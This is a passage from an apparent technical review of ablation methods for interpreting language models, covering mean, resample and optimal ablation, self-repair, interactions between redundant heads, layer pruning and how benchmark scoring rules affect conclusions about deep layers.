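Let *A*(*x*) be the output of part *A* on input *x*, and let *M*(*x*, *a*) be the model's output on *x* when *a* replaces *A*(*x*). The intact model's output is then *M*(*x*, *A*(*x*)), and the common kinds of ablation differ only in their choice of *a*. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the five kinds below and introduces the last one.

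| Ablation | Value of *a* | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything the part contributes, including what it contributes on every input |
| Mean | The average of *A*(*x*′) over a dataset | The way the part's output varies between inputs |
| Resample | *A*(*x*′) for a random input *x*′ | The same variation, with another input's information in its place |
| Counterfactual | *A*(*π*(*x*)), where *π*(*x*) is a matched version of *x* | Only the information that differs between the two versions |
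| Optimal | The constant *a*\* that does the least harm | Whatever no constant can replace |

Skipping a layer zero-ablates everything in it. If *s*ₖ is the residual stream entering layer *k*, the layer normally produces *s*ₖ₊₁ = *s*ₖ + *F*ₖ(*s*ₖ), and skipping it gives *s*ₖ₊₁ = *s*ₖ. Pruning the layer without retraining gives the same scores, because the only difference is that the weights are permanently deleted.

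Suppose an attention head adds 11 to one entry of the residual stream when the subject of a sentence is plural and 9 when it is singular. Later layers were trained only on values near 10. Zero ablation removes the whole amount, while mean ablation replaces it with 10 and so removes only the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. An engineer who plans to delete the head needs the zero-ablation result, while a researcher who wants to know whether the head carries that information needs the mean-ablation result.

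Mean ablation can replace a head's output with a value the head never produces. If a head adds 60 for plural subjects and −40 for equally common singular ones, its mean is 10, which is far from either. Resampling uses the head's output on another, randomly chosen input, so the value is always one that the head really produces. However, that value may conflict with the rest of the stream, for example by indicating a plural subject when other heads have encoded a singular one. Resampling is also noisy, so researchers have to average over several random inputs.

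Counterfactual ablation reduces the conflict by keeping the two inputs nearly identical. It works well for narrow tasks where a researcher can swap one name or one number, but most benchmark questions have no obvious matched version. Li and Janson also point out that the matched input may still contain useful information about the original.

### Separating lost function from disruption

Li and Janson divide the harm done by an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the model was using, and only this share of the harm reflects what the ablated part contributed. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which may make later layers treat the input as a different input, or put them in a state that no training example produced.

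Optimal ablation tries to keep spoofing as small as possible. It uses the constant

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of ℒ(*M*(*X*, *a*), *M*(*X*)),

where *X* ranges over the task's inputs and ℒ measures how far the ablated model's output is from the intact model's. Zero, mean and resample ablation also use values that carry no information about the current input, so they delete just as much. None of them can do less harm than *a*\*, because an average over several replacements cannot be lower than the result for the best one. Li and Janson conclude that any extra harm is spoofing.

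Li and Janson tested this on indirect object identification, a common task in ablation research. The model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They ablated each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 Small and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of loss under this method (median part) |
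|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median part, nearly nine-tenths of the loss under zero ablation was disruption. Counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard, but its correlation with zero ablation was 0.590, so the two methods rank the parts substantially differently.

The choice of method can also change which layers appear to perform a function. Li and Janson studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL by corrupting the subject of a sentence, restoring the original output of a few layers, and measuring how much of the correct answer's probability came back. When they corrupted the subject with random noise, as earlier researchers had, no group of five attention layers restored more than 20.2% at the last token. When they replaced the subject with an optimal constant, layers 30 to 34 restored 42.6%.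 Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 restored 7.0% on average with noise and 1.7% with the constant. The constant therefore localises recall much more sharply, but that alone doesn't show that the result is correct.

There is no formula for *a*\*, so researchers have to find it by training. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on validation questions has not improved for 150 steps.

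Fitting the constant to a task can make an important part look unimportant. If the part supplies the same useful signal on every question, such as that the answer should be a number, the constant can supply it too. Mean ablation also has this problem if the average comes from the same benchmark. And if researchers fit a new constant for each benchmark, they are comparing the effects of different interventions, which makes it hard to judge selectivity. It would be better to fit one constant to a mixture of all the benchmarks.

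Some results don't depend on how part of the network is disabled. Han and colleagues replaced the activations of their selected neurons with values from a matched problem, and got similar results with mean and zero ablation. The three methods disrupt a network in different ways, so their agreement makes disruption a less likely explanation for the results.

### Measuring the dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat the usual methods as different amounts of one intervention. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one of the opposite kind that differed only in the fact it asserted. Suppose that a neuron has activation *a* on one statement and *a*′ on its partner, with midpoint *m*. Forcing the neuron to the value *v* then gives a dose of

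*λ* = 2(*v* − *m*) / (*a* − *a*′).

At *λ* = 1 nothing changes, at *λ* = 0 the neuron has the same value for both statements, and at *λ* = −1 it has the value it normally has for the partner statement.

If the activations are 3 and 1, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, which goes beyond the partner's value. If they are 3 and 2.8, zeroing it gives a dose of −29. Mean ablation is milder but has the same problem. With a dataset mean of 2, the doses are 0 for the first pair and −9 for the second. A researcher who zeroes a neuron throughout a benchmark therefore applies a different intervention to every question, and some of these interventions push the neuron far outside its normal range.

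This suggests choosing the dose deliberately and measuring the effect at several doses between 1 and −1. A smooth decline is easier to interpret than a single drop, which might come from one extreme value. But the method needs paired inputs, and Ahmad and colleagues tested it mainly on single-token true-or-false verdicts.

### Layers, heads, neurons and directions

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons. Testing each layer takes only 12 removals, but each removal deletes many components at once. Removing single neurons is more precise, but there are far more to test, and a function may be spread over so many neurons that removing any one of them changes nothing.

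Removing smaller parts does not always give less noisy results. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that removing single heads gave noisy results, though they had suspected that the noise in earlier work came from removing entire layers. On a narrow task, however, very small parts can matter a lot. Ahmad and colleagues found that one or two neurons in each model accounted for 53% to 57% of the models' ability to separate true statements from false ones. Performance on a benchmark that mixes many kinds of question is less likely to depend so heavily on one or two neurons.

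A direction is a pattern across many entries of a vector, and researchers can remove it without removing any whole part. If *d* is a direction of length 1 and *μ* is the average stream, they replace the stream *s* with

*s*′ = *s* − ((*s* − *μ*) · *d*) *d*.

This fixes the stream's value along *d* at its average and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. It is useful for studying information that no single neuron carries. But the stream is a sum of contributions from many parts, so removing a direction from it shows whether later layers use that information but not which part added it. To test a particular head, researchers have to remove the direction from that head's output only.

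### Choosing candidates before ablating them

A researcher can remove each of 32 layers in turn, but removing each of several hundred thousand neurons usually takes too much compute. Most studies therefore pick candidates using a score that is faster to calculate. Any part that the score misses never gets tested, so the score's errors affect the final account of how the network is organised.

For layers, the usual shortcut is one minus the cosine similarity between the vectors entering and leaving the layer:

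score = 1 − (*s*ₖ · *s*ₖ₊₁) / (‖*s*ₖ‖ ‖*s*ₖ₊₁‖),

averaged over tokens. A layer that barely turns the vector scores close to zero. The shortcut fails when a small turn matters. If a layer changes (100, 1) to (100, −1), its score is only 0.0002, but the answer will be wrong without it if later layers depend on the sign of the second number. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that this can happen in the most extreme way. However small a score one chooses, there is a transformer with perfect accuracy whose lowest-scoring layer has exactly that score, and removing that layer reduces accuracy to zero.

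Real models are less extreme, but the cosine score still predicts accuracy losses poorly. Hinostroza and colleagues ranked the 28 middle layers of Pythia, Mistral and OLMo on ten tasks, first by cosine score and then by the accuracy lost when they removed each layer. The cosine score gave the wrong exact rank in 93.8% of cases, little better than the 96.4% expected from random guessing. When they counted only substantial errors, a more lenient test, the score was still wrong in 53.6% of cases.

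These errors can change a study's conclusion. Pruning by cosine score had suggested that reasoning tasks need nearly all of a model's layers. When Hinostroza and colleagues used measured accuracy instead to choose which layers to remove, Llama-3-8B still scored over 75% on HellaSwag with 22% of its layers removed.

For neurons, many researchers use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of ablating every neuron at once. Han and colleagues used it as follows.

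1. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.
2. They ran the model on both problems and recorded each neuron's activation, *a* on the original and *a*′ on the alternative.
3. They computed *m*, the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative one. This is the difference between the two answers' logits, the scores that a model gives to tokens before turning them into probabilities.
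4. They worked backwards through the network to find the gradient ∂*m*/∂*a*, which gives the rate at which *m* changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly.
5. They multiplied the two to get the estimated effect, (*a*′ − *a*) × ∂*m*/∂*a*, and ranked the neurons by it.

Each pair takes two forward runs and one backward run, however many neurons the model has. But the estimate is linear, because it uses the slope at *a* for the whole change from *a* to *a*′. Suppose that *m* equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. Changing the activation from 3 to 0 lowers *m* by 1, but the estimated effect is zero because the slope at 3 is zero. Changing it from 0.5 to 3 raises *m* by 0.5, but the estimated increase is 2.5.

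Han and colleagues ablated the neurons that the estimate had selected, to check that they mattered. This can identify neurons that only seemed important, but not important ones that the estimate missed. Parts that back each other up are especially easy to miss, because removing one has little effect while the other still works.

### Self-repair

To measure how far later layers compensate for a missing part, researchers compare two effects of removing it. The direct effect is the change in an answer's logit that comes straight from the loss of the part's own output, with everything else held at its intact value. The total effect is the change when later layers are free to respond. Rushing and Nanda define

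self-repair = change in logit − change in the part's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct answer's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the total and direct effects of every layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct one. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also harm the layers that use its output. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They called this the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP blocks normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token, and lower it less when an earlier attention layer is missing. At the middle layers, the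 two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

This model was trained without dropout, which rules out one early explanation for why it still worked with units disabled. Dropout randomly disables units during training, and so might make a network less dependent on them.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, on ordinary text and when only a single head was removed. The model might compensate almost fully for the loss of a head on one token and hardly at all for the loss of the same head on the next, and sometimes it did better without the head. No correction factor can therefore recover a part's true contribution from the loss measured when it is removed.

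Some of the repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before producing its logits, a transformer divides the stream by a number *S* proportional to its length, a step called normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number *S*′ and everything that remains grows. Rushing and Nanda show that if nothing else responds,

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect.

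If the original logit is 20, the head contributed 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.11. The 2% change in scale offsets nearly four-fifths of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this only a rough guide.

Zero ablation makes this worse because it can greatly reduce the norm of the residual stream. For one head in Pythia-160M, zeroing the output could raise the correct answer's logit on tokens where the head had been helping. Someone using only zero ablation might have concluded that the head was harmful. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor at its value in the intact network.

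Self-repair can also occur because a later part was already opposing the part that was removed. Suppose that an early part adds 1 to a logit and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early part also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports a clear case in GPT-2 Small. On the indirect object task, three "name mover" heads raise the logit of the correct name, and two later heads push it back down. Ablating the name movers weakened this opposition, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

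Ahmad and colleagues argue that all self-repair works like this. They found that the contributions of 68 of 81 later directions changed in proportion to the dose, whereas the contribution of a backup that switched on only after a failure should stay flat until the dose became large enough and then jump. Of these 68, 52 moved against the signal the researchers had weakened, as an opposing part would. Straight lines fitted to some doses also predicted the results at others. This is good evidence against such a backup in these models, but it is too narrow to establish their claim about all self-repair, because it covers one main task and the researchers chose directions that promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity.

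The balance also varies between models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated the ten heads of GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the correct name, and the model restored 0.97 logits. Known suppressing heads supplied 0.32 of this by opposing the name less, and all other heads and MLP blocks supplied 0.51. Repair in this model was clearly not confined to a few suppressing heads, but that doesn't refute Ahmad and colleagues, since the 0.51 may include neurons that were also opposing the name before the ablation.

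Gupta and colleagues also found that larger models recovered less of the loss from removing heads. They compared six Pythia models at the same direct loss of 0.5 logits. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it lost. The largest, with 12 billion, was left with a loss of about 0.38. Removing similar heads from a small and a large model may therefore make the function look more localised in the large one, when the difference is in how much the rest of the network compensates.

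Ablation is still useful despite self-repair, because the repair is usually incomplete. Rushing and Nanda note that a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they may stand out even when self-repair greatly reduces their measured effect. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, do not seem to be self-repaired, though Rushing and Nanda describe the evidence for this as anecdotal.

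### When two parts back each other up

Suppose a model scores 80 on a benchmark. It still scores 80 without part A or without part B, but only 40 without both. If we removed only one part at a time, each would seem to contribute nothing, although together they contribute 40 points.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correct name has a 2.57-logit advantage in the intact GPT-2 Small, and that removing all three name mover heads changes this by only 0.28. Eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

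Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, offer a way to share the credit. Remove the parts one at a time in some order, note how many points the score falls when each one goes, and average over all possible orders. In the example, removing A first costs nothing and then removing B costs 40. In the other order, B costs nothing and A costs 40. Each part therefore has a Shapley value of 20, and the two values add up to the whole loss. For *n* parts, with *L*(*S*) as the loss from removing the set *S*, the value of part *i* is

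*φ*ᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*L*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *L*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*.

Shapley values, which divide credit fairly among the parts, don't show how the parts work together. A and B both have a Shapley value of 20 in each of the following three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Score without A | Score without B | Score without both | Interaction |
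|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B duplicate each other | 80 | 80 | 40 | +40 |
| A and B contribute separately | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| A and B are both needed for one process | 40 | 40 | 40 | −40 |

The interaction is the loss from removing both parts minus the sum of the losses from removing each alone. It distinguishes the three cases, so a study of organisation should report it alongside the Shapley values. With benchmark scores, researchers should also check that the interaction doesn't come from a floor effect. If removing A alone reduces the score to chance, removing B as well cannot lower it further, whatever B does.

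Exact Shapley values require testing every possible set of layers, and a 32-layer model has about 4.3 billion sets, compared with only 496 pairs. Researchers can estimate the values by removing the layers in randomly sampled orders. With 100 orders, 32 layers require 3,200 runs of the benchmark. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. In the two-part example, each order gives A either 0 or 40 points, so 100 random orders give a standard error of 2 points. Running each order in reverse as well often reduces the error further. In this example, a single order and its reverse average to 20 points, which is the exact value. Researchers can also save runs by stopping an order once the score reaches chance, because the remaining removals will hardly change it.

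But much of the average in a whole layer's Shapley value would come from networks that no longer work. In a random order, about half of the other layers have already been removed before a given layer, and Mistral-7B collapsed after losing about 35% of its layers in experiments by Gromov and colleagues. It makes more sense to calculate Shapley values within a small group of suspected partners and leave the rest of the network intact. The three name movers and eight backups have only 2,048 possible combinations, few enough to test them all.

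To find the partners, Gong and colleagues start with a set of heads already known to matter. They measure the effect of ablating each remaining head, once with the known set present and once with it removed, and look for heads whose ablation has a larger effect when the set is removed. The increase reflects every interaction between that head and the known set, including those that involve more than two heads. Testing the 141 other heads in GPT-2 Small this way takes 284 evaluations, whereas testing every pair of heads in the model would take 10,296.

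The method ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation, 67% for the best attribution method that used only the intact model, and 50% for guessing. Removing other trios of heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups. The method still depends on the researcher starting with the right set of heads, so it would miss a backup for an unknown part.

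### Retraining after pruning

A score taken after retraining shows how well the smaller network can learn to perform without the removed part, not what that part did before. If the score recovers, the removed part may have done nothing, or other layers may have learned its function.

In the retraining experiments of Hinostroza and colleagues, which layers they removed mattered most when they removed half of the layers. It made little difference when they removed a quarter, and every version did badly when they removed three-quarters. In the scores below, 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect.

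| Share of layers removed | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by cosine score | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.5 | 59.6 | Competitive with both |
| 50% | 42.2 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| 75% | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

Anyone who looked only at the scores for 25% might conclude that the layers are interchangeable, but losses before retraining show that they are not. At 50%, a good choice left twice the score of a random one. Some sets of layers were evidently much harder to do without, at least with this amount of retraining. (Hinostroza and colleagues chose the best of up to ten rounds of training by looking at the test set, which they admit is not ideal, so the scores are probably a little too high.)

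Retraining can still help with interpretation if researchers measure the score before and after it. A loss that disappears after very brief training on unrelated text may have come mostly from disruption, because the network has had little chance to relearn a complex skill. A loss that persists after long training is stronger evidence that the remaining parts cannot easily take over the function. In both cases researchers should give the intact model the same training, since it might improve that model's score too.

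Optimal ablation falls between the two approaches. It also uses training, but trains only the constant that replaces the removed part. The rest of the network is unchanged, so the result still describes the original model.

### Matching the intervention to the question

| Question | Suitable intervention |
|---|---|
| Can an engineer ship the model without this part? | Prune it, retrain if the final product will be retrained, and test the result |
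| Does the score depend on anything the part contributes? | Zero ablation or layer skipping, with mean ablation as a check for disruption |
| Does the model use information that the part takes from each input? | Mean or resample ablation, then optimal ablation if the loss is large |
| Does the part carry one particular piece of information? | Counterfactual ablation with matched inputs, at several doses if possible |
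| Which later parts compensate? | Ablation with a comparison of direct and total effects |
| Do several parts duplicate one another? | Joint ablation, with interactions reported |
| Can the remaining parts learn the function? | Pruning followed by retraining, with random pruning for comparison |

Mean ablation, with the average taken over a mixture of all the benchmarks in the study, is a sensible default for a first map of an ordinary benchmark. It takes little compute, requires no matched questions and usually disrupts the network less than setting outputs to zero. Researchers can then repeat the most important results with resample and optimal ablation. If a part ranks high under only one method, the first explanation to check is that the method produced the ranking.

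## Choosing benchmarks and scoring rules

Gromov and colleagues removed up to half the layers, mostly deep ones, from some open language models, and the models still answered MMLU's multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. Song and colleagues later removed layers from two newer models and scored MMLU in three ways. When they compared the probabilities of possible answers, only the earliest layers seemed to matter much. When they had the models write out their answers, removing middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially. The questions were the same, so whether the deep layers looked useful depended on the scoring rule.

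### The dispute over deep layers

Gromov and colleagues tested seven models with between 2.7 and 70 billion parameters. To remove *n* layers, they cut out the run of *n* consecutive layers whose input and output vectors pointed in the most similar directions. They usually retrained the model briefly afterwards, but the flat stretch in the MMLU scores was only a little shorter without retraining.

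The same removals made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, so the deep layers had to be useful for something. Gromov and colleagues considered whether models need these layers for reasoning or for writing many tokens before answering. They tested Llama-2-70B on HellaSwag, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and on MMLU with a chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell as soon as any layers were removed. Scores on MMLU with a chain of thought stayed flat at first, as they had without one. They took this as initial evidence that deep layers serve reasoning rather than lengthy writing.

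The chain-of-thought result is weaker than it looks. The intact model scored about 69% on MMLU when it answered directly and about 43% when it reasoned first. If writing out its reasoning did not help the intact model, damaging that reasoning might not lower its score.

Song and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B without retraining. On GSM8K, where the model has to write its solution, Qwen3-8B's score fell sharply when they removed a layer such as 6, 23 or 35, by more than 50 points in the worst cases. The pattern was similar whether the prompt contained one worked example or four.

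These findings conflict less than they seem to. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, numbered from 0, so layer 35 is the last one, and Gromov and colleagues had concluded that nobody should remove the last layer. Layer 6 is too early to be in the deeper half of the model. Layer 23 is in that half, but they never claimed that every deeper layer was dispensable in every model. In older Qwen models, they could remove only about 20% of the layers before MMLU scores collapsed, which would be about seven layers in a model of this size.

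The HellaSwag results are harder to reconcile. In Llama-2-70B, removing any run of layers lowered the score. Gromov and colleagues class HellaSwag as a reasoning test, so they concluded that reasoning depends on deep layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing single middle or late layers made almost no difference. Song and colleagues class it as a knowledge test, so they concluded that knowledge depends on shallow layers. Both results may be right, since losses too small to notice when one layer is removed can add up when many are. But the two papers used opposite results to support the same claim, that knowledge is shallow and reasoning is deep, largely because they classed the benchmark differently.

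A second difficulty is that the knowledge tests in this dispute are mostly multiple choice, while the reasoning tests mostly require a written answer. Song and colleagues have results for Llama-3.1-8B that separate the two.

| | Choosing among listed answers | Writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly knowledge | MMLU: losses concentrated in the earliest layers | MMLU: substantial losses in middle and deep layers too |
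| Mathematics | MathQA: losses of up to about 6 points in early layers, continuing into the middle | GSM8K: losses of 60 points or more at the worst layers, mainly early and middle |

Comparing MMLU with GSM8K changes both the subject and the scoring rule. On MMLU alone, changing the scoring rule is enough to make deep layers matter. This model's GSM8K losses are also not clearly concentrated in the deep layers. Song and colleagues place them in the middle and deep layers in an experiment with eight worked examples, but in the early and middle layers in another with a chain-of-thought prompt. There is fairly good evidence that writing an answer needs more of the network than choosing one, but much weaker evidence that reasoning in particular needs the deep layers.

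### Why choosing and writing give different results

When a multiple-choice question is scored by probability, the correct option only has to be more probable than the other options. For example, a model might give the letters A to D logits of 12, 9, 8 and 7, where A is correct, and give its best other token a logit of 6. If an ablation lowers the logits of all four letters by 7 and changes nothing else, A is still more probable than B, C and D, so the model still gets the question right. But if the model has to write its answer, it now starts with the other token, because A's logit has fallen to 5, and the scoring program may find no answer.

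Writing an answer also requires the model to succeed at many tokens in a row. If a damaged model has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each token of making a mistake it cannot recover from, it completes a 10-token answer without such a mistake 99% of the time, a 300-token answer 74% of the time and a 5,000-token answer 0.7% of the time. Real models sometimes correct their mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but it shows how slight damage could ruin a long solution without affecting any part specialised for reasoning.

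The score of a completely broken model also depends on the scoring rule. It scores 25% if it picks among four options at random, but 0 if it has to write an answer and produces nonsense. If the intact model scored 68% under both rules, a complete breakdown would lower its score by 43 points on multiple choice and 68 on written answers. Song and colleagues report raw differences in accuracy, so some of the extra damage they found with written answers may come from this lower floor.

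They conclude that scoring written answers measures a model's dependence on depth more faithfully than comparing probabilities does. This treats the larger loss as the truer one, which is right for testing whether a pruned model is usable. For a claim about where a network stores its knowledge, comparing probabilities may be the better test, because it shows whether the damaged model still assigns the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, even if it can no longer write that answer.

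### Long reasoning

Newer studies have used problems whose solutions run to thousands of tokens. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU and on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a mathematics competition. MMLU accuracy declined gradually as they removed layers. AIME accuracy fell sharply after they removed just one layer and was near zero once they had removed 10% of the layers. In a separate experiment that varied the limit on thinking tokens, performance mostly held up with one layer removed and collapsed with two or three removed. They used a language model to judge the answers, so odd formatting is unlikely to explain the losses. Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 worked solutions improved the pruned models but did not fully restore their performance.

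With one layer missing, a related model called s1.1-7B correctly found a prime number needed partway through an AIME problem, but then kept repeating the same statement about it and never reached the final answer. On another problem, it kept rechecking cases that could not yield a solution. These failures are good evidence that the model could no longer finish a long argument, but not that the missing layer had done the algebra.

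The effects of solution length and problem difficulty are also hard to separate. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports a pruned model that lost 1.9 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on the harder MATH-500 and 14.0 on AIME. Harder problems need longer solutions, so either could be responsible. The token limit may also have contributed. The model wrote longer solutions after pruning, and the share of AIME solutions that hit the limit rose by 13.1 points, almost as much as accuracy fell. On GSM8K, its reasoning grew from 386 to 799 tokens with little change in accuracy, but a low enough token limit would have caused a large loss there too.

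Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, tested a higher limit. They worked mainly with models that contain many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Doubling the limit raised AIME accuracy by 7.7 points for a model with 30% of its experts removed, but accuracy stayed near 0.4% when 30% of the same model's layers were removed instead.

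They also asked whether a damaged model has lost an answer or merely finds it less often. If *c* of *n* attempts at a problem are correct, the chance that a random selection of *k* attempts includes at least one correct answer is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The average over all problems is the model's coverage. A model that used to solve a problem half the time and now solves it 1% of the time has lost nearly all its accuracy, yet it would still succeed at least once in 500 attempts 99% of the time.

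With half its experts removed, GLM-4.7-Flash kept 75.8% of its accuracy and all of its coverage, averaged over four benchmarks, so correct answers became rarer but did not disappear. With roughly half its layers removed, it kept 5.4% of its coverage. This comparison is slightly biased against layer removal, because removing a layer also removes its attention block and reduces the computation per token, while removing experts leaves that computation nearly unchanged.

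When *k* is large, random guessing can score well. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get about 87% of the problems right at least once in 2,048 attempts. With 80% of its experts removed, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed 1,319 attempts to reach 90% of the intact model's coverage, a level the intact model reached in 20. Random guessing would have covered about 73% of the problems in 1,319 attempts, so this result is poor evidence that the pruned model could still solve them. With half its experts removed, the model needed only 22 attempts, too few for guessing to explain the result.

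### A benchmark is not a function

GSM8K tests several abilities at once, as MMLU does. Besides doing the arithmetic, the model has to read the problem, recall facts such as the number of minutes in an hour, and put the answer where the scoring program can extract it.

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried to measure the mixture by ablation.

1. They listed ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and long-term knowledge, and had a language model write 2,000 four-option questions for each.
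2. For each ability, they scored every weight *θ* in the model's MLP blocks by |∂*L*/∂*θ* × *θ*|, where *L* is the model's error on those questions. This estimates how much the error would change if the weight were zero.
3. They set the top 1.024% of these weights to zero and tested the damaged model on ten standard benchmarks.
4. They calculated an Ability Impact Score (AIS) for each combination of ability and benchmark.

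The AIS, like the relevance score of Hinostroza and colleagues, is the share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost, but it can exceed 1 if accuracy falls below chance.

In Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K scored 0.091 for long-term knowledge and 0.087 for understanding relationships between entities, but only 0.060 for quantitative reasoning. LogiQA, a test of logic, scored 0.033 for reasoning about time and 0.019 for deduction. Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities and that their labels often don't show which ones.

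GSM8K very likely does depend on long-term knowledge, but inferring this from these scores is circular. The argument assumes that the deleted weights serve long-term knowledge and little else, which is a claim of functional localisation that researchers normally test with benchmarks. Anyone who then uses the resulting profile to interpret GSM8K losses in another ablation study has assumed what that study was meant to show. The scores would be the same if the weights picked out by trivia questions were also used for arithmetic.

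In an independent check by Kim and colleagues, ten volunteers matched 92.2% of a sample of the questions to the intended ability. This shows how people interpret the questions, but not what the weights do. All ten sets also use four-option questions, so weights that handle that format could rank highly for every ability.

Some of the results seem to reflect how fragile the benchmark is more than which ability was removed. Across all ten abilities, scores range only from 0.09 to 0.13 on the programming benchmark MBPP and from 0.02 to 0.04 on HellaSwag. Scores on HumanEval, another programming test, vary more, from 0.05 to 0.33. Kim and colleagues also report that removing some abilities improved LogiQA by one or two points, and suggest that irrelevant abilities interfere. But the most negative LogiQA score is −0.0098, which on a four-option test cannot mean a gain of more than 0.7 points.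 Other published figures are also inconsistent. For contextual recall on Natural Questions, an open-ended trivia test, a fall in accuracy from 17.9% to 12.0% implies an AIS of 0.33, but the main table lists 0.09. I would not rank abilities on differences of a few hundredths.

Researchers can avoid this circularity by changing the questions instead of the network. GSM8K tests recall if the intact model scores higher when the problems supply the relevant facts, and it tests calculation if the model scores higher when smaller numbers replace larger ones, such as 4 for 417. Neither experiment requires an assumption about where the network keeps these abilities. Testing each ablated model on new questions for all ten abilities would also show whether removing "quantitative reasoning" leaves the other nine intact.

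### Floors and ceilings

An ablation can lower scores on two tests by different numbers of points even when both measure the same function. If it lowers a four-option test score from 50% to 37.5% and a free-response score from 40% to 20%, the raw losses are 12.5 and 20 points. But guessing would score 25% on the first test and about 0% on the second, so the model lost half its above-chance score on each (12.5 points of 25, and 20 of 40).

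This correction works poorly when the intact model scores close to chance. If the model scores 27% on a four-option test, where chance is 25%, losing one point counts as losing half of its ability. The chance level also needs checking. If 60% of the correct answers in a yes/no test are "yes", a broken model that always answers "yes" scores 60%, not 50%.

Ceiling effects hide damage when a benchmark is too easy. A model that can look up a value in a list of 200 pairs will still score 100% on lists of ten pairs after an ablation cuts its capacity to 100 pairs, so the removed part will appear to play no role in lookup.

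Song and colleagues may have met this problem. Llama-3.1-8B still looked up values almost perfectly after any one of its later layers was removed. They suspected that the model was too strong for the task to reveal what those layers did, so they repeated the experiment with the older LLaMA-1 7B and found that removing layer 8 or layer 10 noticeably lowered its score. This is consistent with a ceiling effect, but the two models may also be organised differently. Testing the newer model on longer lists would have been more direct.

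Correcting for chance does not remove a ceiling effect, so it is better to adjust the difficulty until the intact model scores somewhat above the midpoint between chance and perfect. That midpoint is about 62% for a four-option test and 50% for a free-response test. The intact model should also score at about the same level on the tests being compared, as the example of two tasks sharing one ability showed.

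### When the whole model breaks

An ablation can leave a model barely able to do anything. Someone who tests only one function can easily mistake this general breakdown for the loss of that function.

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads with specific functions using compressed sensing, which finds a few important items among many from a small number of combined measurements. To find the mathematics heads among the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B, they switched off 100 different random sets of about 2% of the heads, measuring accuracy on 100 GSM8K questions each time. They then fitted a linear regression that favours coefficients of zero, and took the five heads whose removal was estimated to reduce accuracy most.

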